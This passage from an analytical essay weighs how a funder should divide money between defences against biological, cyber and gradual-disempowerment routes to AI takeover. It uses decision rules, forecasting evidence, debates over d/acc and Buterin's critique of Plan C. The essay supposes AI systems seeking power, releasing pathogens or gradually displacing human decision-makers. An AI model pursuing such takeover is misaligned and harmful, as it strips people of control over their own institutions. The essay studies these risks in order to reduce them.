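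A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is even weaker evidence about routes to takeover. It gives some reason to trust a person's view of when AI will be able to design a pathogen, but little reason to trust their view of whether an AI would use one before companies had handed over most of their decisions. Todd notes that most forecasters, including those who underestimated AI's abilities, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Gradual disempowerment depends on such effects. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath results don't help much in judging whether the effects are merely late or capable AI will arrive well before the economy relies on it, which would make sudden takeover relatively more likely.

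The evidence for consulting many forecasters is better than the evidence for seeking out the best ones. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Unless someone tests forecasters on questions about the routes themselves, an evaluator has little basis for giving some forecasters much more weight than others.

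### Keeping the camps apart

One attempt to settle such a conflict through discussion had little success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and debate between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

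Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of a severely bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30% respectively. The participants disagreed about the size of the risk, not its routes, but their experience suggests that camps 1 and 2 would be unlikely to agree soon.

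If the camps won't combine their probabilities, the funder can work out how each portfolio would perform under each camp's probabilities. A portfolio's regret is how much more risk it leaves than the best portfolio would, if a given camp is right. The best portfolio for camp 1 is 5, 5, 0, which leaves a risk of 0.494. The best for camp 2 is 0, 0, 10, which leaves a risk of 0.685. The regrets in the table come from unrounded figures.

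| Units on biology, cyber and gradual disempowerment | Risk if camp 1 is right | Risk if camp 2 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.494 | 0.874 | 0.188 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0.540 | 0.814 | 0.129 |
| 3.25, 3.25, 3.5 | 0.586 | 0.776 | 0.091 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 0.641 | 0.744 | 0.147 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0.921 | 0.685 | 0.427 |

Backing camp 2 completely and being wrong loses more than twice as much as backing camp 1 completely and being wrong, because defences against the two attacks are assumed to be four times as tractable as defences against gradual disempowerment. Neglecting them therefore wastes a better opportunity. If gradual disempowerment were the more tractable problem, the imbalance could be reversed.

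### Rules for choosing

A funder who follows expected value gives each camp a weight and picks the portfolio with the lowest average risk. With equal weights, this is the 4, 4, 2 split, which leaves an average risk of 0.677. If the weights are right, no other rule removes more risk on average. But this argument depends entirely on the weights, and the evidence on track records isn't enough to determine them.

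The least-regret rule uses no explicit weights and picks the portfolio whose largest regret is smallest, here about 3.25, 3.25, 3.5. Under equal weights, that portfolio leaves an average risk of 0.681, only 0.004 above the lowest achievable. For a funder who has no idea which camp to believe, that is a small increase in exchange for protection against a bad mistake. A funder with some idea may find the rule perverse, since it ignores how plausible each camp is. The rule also implies weights, since someone who gave camp 2 a 59% chance of being right would choose the same portfolio on expected value.

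Minimising regret is different from preparing for the worst. A funder who wanted the lowest risk under whichever camp's probabilities made it higher would choose 1.7, 1.7, 6.7, the best split against an AI that can switch freely between all three routes. This split leaves a risk of 0.717 whichever camp is right, but its regret is 0.222 if camp 1 is right.

Large foundations often use a separate budget for each worldview. Karnofsky defended this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours a certain kind of giving. The argument against spreading money is that philanthropists can't go bankrupt by failing to do good, so they should back their best guess and accept the risk of achieving nothing.

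Karnofsky argues for dividing money among worldviews, partly because of diminishing returns. Suppose that giving ten times as much to a cause achieves only twice as much, and that one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others. Putting everything into the best one achieves 10 units of good (5 × 2), while dividing the money equally achieves 14 (5 + 9). He also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. Each might promise to fund the others' most important causes up to a point, since a rich person would lose at most half of what they could achieve and a poor one would gain far more. A funder that has hired staff in several fields can also change direction quickly if it revises its best guess.

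In the running example, giving each camp half the budget produces the 2.5, 2.5, 5 portfolio. It does worse than the least-regret portfolio on regret and worse than both that and the 4, 4, 2 split on average risk. The formula already includes diminishing returns, so that part of Karnofsky's case gives separate budgets no extra advantage here. (He doesn't argue for equal shares, and a smaller share for camp 2 would do better in this example.)

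Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, identifies another problem with fixed budgets. Suppose that this year one unit of money buys 3 points of biological protection or 1 point of protection against gradual disempowerment, because biology has better projects. Next year the figures are reversed. Moving one unit from disempowerment to biology this year, and one unit back next year, adds 2 points of protection in each field. Fixed yearly budgets prevent these transfers. Letting the fields trade money between years would allow them, but the exchange rate would then depend on which side bargains harder. Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of work in different fields directly, but concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes.

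Separate budgets make more sense when people disagree about what matters than when they disagree about probabilities. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now justifies the practice mainly on the grounds that some values have no common scale, and accepts that it will therefore fail to maximise impact by any single standard. Camps 1 and 2 have a common scale, because both want to make the same outcomes less likely and disagree about which is likelier. The argument better fits the dispute over comfortable disempowerment, which one side considers a catastrophe and the other a good outcome. A funder could reasonably reserve money for the first side without claiming to know how to average the two views.

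Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, starts with a candidate plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test the plan under many combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. A real analysis might use thousands of cases. The table below uses six, which vary the camp and the tractability of gradual disempowerment, and gives the regret in each.

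| Portfolio | Camp 1, k = 0 | Camp 1, k = 0.05 | Camp 1, k = 0.1 | Camp 2, k = 0 | Camp 2, k = 0.05 | Camp 2, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.379 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.251 |
| 3.25, 3.25, 3.5 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.112 |

The first three portfolios do worst when gradual disempowerment is both likely and fairly tractable. If nothing works against it (k = 0), the funder loses little by ignoring it, even if camp 2 is completely right. This suggests starting near 4, 4, 2, funding pilot projects on gradual disempowerment early, and moving money there if the pilots work.

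People who will never agree on a probability can still use this method to agree on which assumptions would make a plan fail. But analysts have to choose which assumptions to vary, over what range, and how bad a result counts as failure. The table also doesn't determine which portfolio to choose, since a funder who fears wasting money on a hopeless cause and one who fears missing a solvable problem could read the same six columns and choose differently.

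### Where the decision flips

A funder often doesn't need an exact probability, only to know which side of a threshold it lies on. To compare two portfolios, the funder works out what switching would cost if camp 1 is right and what it would save if camp 2 is right. The portfolios tie when the weight on camp 2 equals:

cost ÷ (cost + saving)

Moving from 5, 5, 0 to 4, 4, 2 is worse by 0.0461 if camp 1 is right and better by 0.0598 if camp 2 is right, so the switch is worthwhile if camp 2 has more than a 43.5% chance of being right. Smaller steps are worthwhile at lower probabilities, as shown in the next table, which lists the best allocation of effort for each weight.

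| Weight on camp 2 | Pooled probability of gradual disempowerment | Best effort on it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 0 |
| 37% | 42% | 0 (the threshold) |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 units |
| 59% | 55% | 3.5 units |
| 75% | 65% | 6.2 units |
| 95% | 77% | 10 units |

Defences against gradual disempowerment are worth funding only if its probability is above about 42%. The published starting points are 36% and 59%, so only the higher one justifies any spending. But the threshold depends on tractability, and at a k of 0.1 it drops to about 27%. A probability of 36% would then justify spending 2.1 units, and 59% would justify 6.8. Evidence that a remedy works could therefore settle whether to start funding these defences, even if nobody changed their estimate of the probability.

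### What it is worth paying to find out

Suppose research could reveal which camp is right before the funder spends anything on defences. If the funder gives both camps equal weight, this would cut the expected risk from 0.677 to 0.590, the average of the lowest risks achievable under each camp's probabilities. The funder could spend up to 2.9 of its 10 units on the research and be no worse off.

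Real research rarely gives such a clear answer. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The groups also wanted different evidence, with the worried group interested in progress in alignment and the sceptics in signs of lethal technologies or an AI that actually seeks power.

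McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to write more useful forecasting questions. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their minds, and used the answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question is informative if forecasters expect its answer to change their probability a lot, so a question about a shocking event that will almost certainly not happen scores badly. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those written with this method were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites.

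One of the top scorers was a warning sign that McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment". It would have occurred if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election by 2030, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the value of knowing the final outcome, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The score measures evidence about extinction, so it doesn't show that the event would separate camp 1 from camp 2, though an event of this kind looks promising for that purpose.

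Suppose, with invented numbers, that camp 1 gives such an event a 10% chance and camp 2 gives it 40%. A funder who starts with equal weights should give it a 25% chance. If it happens, the weight on camp 2 rises to 80% (0.4 ÷ 0.5) and the best effort on gradual disempowerment rises from 2.0 to 7.1 units. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 40% and the best effort to 0.4 units. Knowing the answer in advance would lower the expected risk from 0.677 to 0.663, which is worth about 0.6 units. A funder who had already spent the budget could not use the answer, so a question that resolves in 2030 is mainly useful to someone who can hold money back until then. Waiting has a disadvantage if defences take years to build.

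Even an interesting study is no use for choosing a portfolio if none of its possible results would change the choice. For example, a funder might give camp 2 a weight of 20% and consider a study that would move the weight to either 5% or 35%. Both are below the threshold of 37%, so the funder would spend nothing on gradual disempowerment either way. Before paying for a study, funders can write down what they would do after each possible result, and spend the money elsewhere if they would do the same thing every time.

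### Common misuses

Three decimal places are useful for checking arithmetic, but they don't show how well anyone knows the inputs. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Experts' answers may vary less with the wording of the question, but a difference of 0.004 is still too small to show that one portfolio is better than another. In the running example, anything from 2 to 3.5 units on gradual disempowerment is defensible, and a funder might as well choose within that range on practical grounds.

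An evaluator can also easily get the answer they want by splitting camps. Suppose an evaluator who dislikes work on gradual disempowerment splits camp 1 into people who mainly fear plague and people who mainly fear hacking, then gives all three camps equal weight. No expert has changed their mind, but the average probability of gradual disempowerment falls to 40%, and the best amount of effort to devote to it falls from 2.0 units to zero. Splitting camp 2 instead raises the probability to 60% and the effort to 4.7 units.

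Counting a camp twice doesn't change the least-regret portfolio, because the second copy adds no new regret, but adding an extreme camp can. Adding a camp that gives gradual disempowerment a 98% probability raises the least-regret effort on that route from 3.5 to 5.2 units, and adding one that gives it zero lowers the effort to 2.6. Some people may hold views close to these, and excluding them could be as self-serving as including them. An evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a camp, such as a minimum number of qualified people who hold the view and have defended it in public.

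A funder can also abuse pooling methods and decision rules by trying several and reporting the one that suits them. The safest course is to write down the list of expert camps, the pooling method and the decision rule before anyone calculates the results, and to publish the results under the rejected rules as well.

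## Does d/acc favour vivid and tractable threats?

Balvi, Buterin's funding organisation, pays for biological defence, and many of his most concrete proposals concern clean air and secure software. Critics could say this focus reflects vividness, since people overrate threats that are easy to picture, such as plagues and hackers. Defenders can answer that air filters and software patches are tractable, while nobody knows how to stop a slow loss of influence. The grants themselves do little to show whether the focus comes from that error of judgement or from tractability, which may be a good reason for it.

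### What the experiments show

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people said the first for most of them, presumably because words that start with K, for example, are easier to think of. In another experiment, people heard a list with the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the famous people.

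Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a similar pattern for causes of death. People thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, but disease killed roughly 15 times as many. Two newspapers had run more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease, so readers had more examples of accidents to remember.

Forecasters can't recall an AI takeover, so they have to imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment closer to that task. At a forecasting conference in 1982, some professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more probable, since it adds a condition, but its geometric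 mean estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break. A detailed story about an AI takeover could raise estimates in the same way, whether it describes an AI that hacks a laboratory and releases a virus or a gradual disempowerment of humans.

Naming a vivid cause can also raise the amount people will pay for insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death from terrorism, but only $12.03 for insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

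Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that students and members of a US civic group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths. Laypeople's rankings depended heavily on dread, a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

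This research supports the critics less than it might seem to. The dread cluster also includes risks that threaten future generations and risks that are hard to reduce, and gradual disempowerment has both qualities. Someone who chose causes by dread alone would be drawn towards intractable problems, the opposite of what critics say d/acc does. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed experiments on vivid presentation and found little evidence that vivid wording or pictures change people's judgements by themselves. Critics therefore need to show that funders overrate some routes because they are easier to recall or imagine, not just that plagues make dramatic stories.

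### What would count as evidence about funders

Buterin's writing contains evidence for both answers. He opens his 2025 review with a scene set in 2042, when a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid is spreading. People carry pocket air testers, put on a mask if the tester beeps, and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over. Such a scene would be much harder to write about a ministry that slowly hands its work to AI. But the defences he chooses are often dull. He would rather protect supply chains than build missile shields, although missiles are far easier to picture.

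The timing of Balvi's grants is just as ambiguous. The money dates from 2021, and a donor who started paying for clean air then could have been overreacting to the pandemic or learning from it. Everyone could easily recall the pandemic, but it had also taught people things they hadn't known. Buterin's own lessons include the World Health Organization's long delay in accepting that Covid was airborne, and the possibility that government-funded research caused the outbreak.

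An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give grantmakers proposals that cost the same and remove the same stated amount of takeover risk, and vary at random whether each proposal concerns an engineered plague or the loss of human officials. If the grantmakers consistently offered more for the plague version, that would suggest bias. They might instead doubt the stated figure for the officials, so researchers should also ask them how much risk they think each project would remove. A preference that remained after allowing for those answers would be much better evidence of bias than any list of grants. It could still reflect a difference in values, because some grantmakers may not think that a comfortable loss of influence is very bad.

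### Why builders might pass over gradual disempowerment

The critics can make their case without appealing to psychology. A movement of people who build things may pass over gradual disempowerment because it involves no single alarming event and gives them few products to build and no natural customer to sell to.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) suggests in its headline that gradual disempowerment may be the hardest scenario to stop. Researchers told CBS that the time to prepare is now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". The report begins with new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The public would see gradual disempowerment in much the same way, as a series of ordinary product launches, none of which would seem to need an emergency response.

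Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, give the same reason for concern: "no single change appears catastrophic". For example, suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote and replaces its members with AI systems one at a time. After two replacements, the three remaining people can still outvote the AI systems. The third replacement lets the AI systems decide everything without the people, but it looks the same as the second to anyone who isn't counting votes.

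Moon and Boudreaux recommend that companies and governments track how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They also want organisations to test whether they could put people back in charge, which means keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so.

It is hard to see who would pay for this. A hospital buys an air filter because its own patients benefit. An insurance company might keep a trained claims department in reserve in case it wants to take decisions back from AI. It would then have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, but most of the benefit would go to the rest of society. This is the public-goods problem that Nielsen raised about Buterin's first essay.

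Meanwhile, customers pay for work that makes the problem worse. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo began in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. Its cars drove reliably there, and the data they gathered helped them drive elsewhere. Skorburg thinks AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but expects companies to close the gap largely by rebuilding human work around AI. Skorburg worries most about this rebuilding, "not a rebellion", and a start-up could already sell it as a service.

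This argument also weakens the appeal to tractability, because a problem can be tractable even if no company could sell a solution to it. For example, a law that reserves certain decisions for people might remove a lot of risk per dollar. Founders who judge tractability by what they could build will underrate remedies that depend on legislation or on how organisations are run.

The argument works better against start-ups than against Balvi, which gives money away and doesn't need customers. There is also more to build than the argument implies. Software that records which decisions people still make could have many buyers if regulators required such records. But it's unclear what else would help. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours says that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it's unclear what anyone could do about it, and calls for more people to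 clarify the issue.

### The case for d/acc's priorities

Defenders of d/acc can deny that it neglects capture, since spreading power is a defence against capture. Buterin argues that the centre is often the source of the risk, and that a decentralised approach deals with this better than a safety plan that puts one organisation in charge. If no company or government has a decisive advantage, none can easily capture the others.

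That works best when somebody is trying to take control. If a thousand companies of equal size each replaced their staff with AI, people would lose influence without any company gaining much power over the rest. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays*, a reading group's notes, records a similar objection. Some members found Buterin's focus on the balance of power useful, while others thought a general loss of control to complexity explained the present better. They also doubted that everything can be decentralised, citing nineteenth-century railways, which needed too much capital for tinkerers to build. The largest AI data centres may be more like railways than software in this respect.

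Another argument for d/acc is that biological and cyber defences protect against human attackers whatever AI does. This argument is strong for anyone who doubts that AI will ever seek power. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. He thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Clean air would protect those people too, both from pathogens released by terrorists with AI help and from ordinary winter infections.

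But good institutions are also useful whatever AI does. Competition law restrains monopolies, and stronger local councils can deal with bad landlords. A funder who gives air filters extra credit for preventing flu has to give institutions extra credit for reducing corruption. The comparison may still favour biological defences if their ordinary benefits are larger.

Defenders also argue that builders should do what they are good at and leave institutions to others. A cryptographer who can secure a hospital's computers might be a poor lobbyist. This argument justifies how people spend their working hours better than how they spend their money, since a donor with no political talent can still pay a political scientist. It also assumes that others will do the institutional work. If everyone with money leaves it to someone else, it goes undone, even though each person's choice can look sensible.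 D/acc also has more institutional expertise than the argument implies. Buterin has spent years on methods for allocating public money, and people in the movement have built tools for voting and deliberation.

Defenders of d/acc could cite existing government funding for biosecurity and cyber defence as proof that these threats are serious, but that funding also gives private donors a reason to look elsewhere. In the running example, suppose governments have already put 5 units of effort into biological defence and 5 into cyber defence. If the example's probabilities describe a world without those programmes, a donor with 10 more units should put about 8.7 of them into defence against gradual disempowerment, instead of the 2 recommended earlier.

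If forecasters had the government programmes in mind when they gave those probabilities, the donor is counting the programmes twice, and the answer goes back to 2 units. Critics who say that biosecurity is crowded therefore need to know what the forecasts assumed. They could also be right if governments have already taken the best projects, which is a possibility the formula leaves out. Defenders can answer that governments leave gaps. If health authorities took years to accept that Covid was airborne, they may well have underfunded clean air.

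### Buterin on concentrated power

The charge that d/acc ignores institutional capture became harder to defend in November 2026, when Buterin criticised a plan for superintelligence by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes Plan C, which is meant for a world in which nobody manages to negotiate a global pause. Under the plan, if the leading AI companies take alignment seriously, they pause together for as long as their lead over less careful companies lasts. They spend that time on alignment research, with help from AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before their rivals catch up. Alexander would prefer a global pause and calls Plan C dangerous, but he defends it as a fallback in response to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people at these companies are morally obliged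 to stop and warn the public even if the race continues without them.

Buterin thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly domineering calls to win the AI race. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and conclude that the good guys should build it first. Alexander once wrote that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin's main objection is that a lead in AI is like violence in this respect. He would judge a plan by what happens if everyone follows it, and people with opposite aims can all be convinced that they are the good guys.

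He also thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a trusted few act on behalf of everyone else. He has only medium confidence in all of this.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises what Buterin expects if several laboratories adopt Plan C. Each may treat a faster or less careful rival as a threat, even though all of them claim to be protecting the public. The need to stay ahead encourages secrecy, and a small circle of executives, advisers and officials ends up making the decisions about AI. Other countries come to depend on a few companies. The laboratories' plans to share the wealth focus on their own countries' citizens and give people abroad no enforceable claim.

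Alexander answers part of Buterin's objection by arguing that the race already exists, so the leading companies will be some number of months ahead and can use that time well or badly. The objection is strongest against Plan C's proposal to widen the lead, because doing so may speed up the race the plan is meant to help people survive.

Most of what Buterin fears here is closer to AI-enabled human takeover than to gradual disempowerment, because a small group ends up in command. But two of his points apply to both. Countries can become dependent on a few AI companies without anyone plotting it, and people who have no enforceable share of AI's profits lose bargaining power as their work loses value. Buterin does pay attention to institutions, but it is less clear whether his remedies would help when nobody is in command.

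### Would open models help?

Buterin's remedies include spreading defensive AI tools widely, so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions each hold part of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that no organisation controls all of it. He sympathises with laboratories that publish their weights. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools.

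*Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also takes the economic argument seriously. It says that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and that this could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The drawback, it says, is that nobody can then stop criminals from using the model.

Open models also affect how fast AI replaces people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed laboratory rents out an AI worker for $45,000 a year and spends $10,000 a year running it. An employer who uses it to replace someone who costs $60,000 a year saves $15,000, and the laboratory makes $35,000. If an equally good open model costs $12,000 a year to run, the same person loses the job, but the employer saves $48,000 and the laboratory makes nothing. Competition may lead employers to pass much of that saving on to customers. But the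 lower price also makes it worth automating every job that costs an employer between $12,000 and $45,000 a year, which it wasn't at the laboratory's price.

In this example, open models divide the gains more widely and automate more work. They would slow gradual disempowerment if the main problem is that a few rich companies can buy political influence, but speed it up if the main problem is that nobody needs human labour. They would also make some of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose harder to apply, because a government can tax three laboratories more easily than thousands of people who run their own models.

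Agreements are also harder to keep among many developers. Suppose developers agree to reserve certain decisions for people, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers (0.9³) and 4% with 30 (0.9³⁰). Some agreements can survive a few cheats, but under competition, developers who hold back lose ground to those who don't. Buterin makes this point when he argues against slowing technology down, saying that whoever "cheats" the most will get ahead. A country that insisted on human officials would face the same pressure. Three laboratories wouldn't necessarily do better, though, because if each wanted a decisive lead, the chance of each keeping its word might be far below 90%.

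Among the other distributed defences, air filters and outbreak sensors don't make it more profitable to replace staff. A personal AI that checks what its owner reads might protect them from manipulation, but it might also become another adviser whose judgement replaces their own. Splitting a model's weights between countries could give each a veto over its use, but it wouldn't restrict models that anyone can already download.

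Open models therefore look like a reasonable defence against a small group seizing control, but a doubtful one against gradual disempowerment. They would probably speed up economic disempowerment unless people also gained some lasting claim on what AI produces, for example through public wealth funds.

### How to tell bias from sound choice

We would expect d/acc to react differently to the same news depending on whether bias, sound choice or the search for customers mainly drives its priorities. The table shows the expected reactions in each case.

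| Event | Vividness | Tractability | Need for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot shows that a remedy for gradual disempowerment works | Little changes | Money moves to the remedy | Money moves only if someone can sell it |
| A frightening outbreak reveals nothing new about risks or defences | Biology funding jumps | Little changes | Funding rises if customers start buying |
| Large trials show that a biological defence does little | Funding continues | Money moves to better projects | Funding continues while sales hold up |
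| A donor who needs no revenue chooses the projects | The tilt remains | The tilt follows the donor's estimates | The tilt shrinks |

Real events will rarely be this clear-cut. An outbreak nearly always provides some new information, even if only about how badly governments respond. The third row may be the easiest to check soon, because trials in care homes have already found much smaller effects than laboratory tests suggested. Those results don't rule out a useful benefit, so a funder could reasonably pay for stronger filters and a better trial. It would be harder to justify buying more of the same filters while still citing the laboratory figure.

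Past decisions can also show whether a funder's appeal to tractability is sincere. If a funder looked for projects on gradual disempowerment, considered several and wrote down why each would fail, it has judged the problem's tractability rather than assumed the answer without looking. Funders could publish their estimates of each route's probability and tractability before they choose their grants. Outsiders could then check whether the grants match the estimates and whether the estimates change with the evidence.
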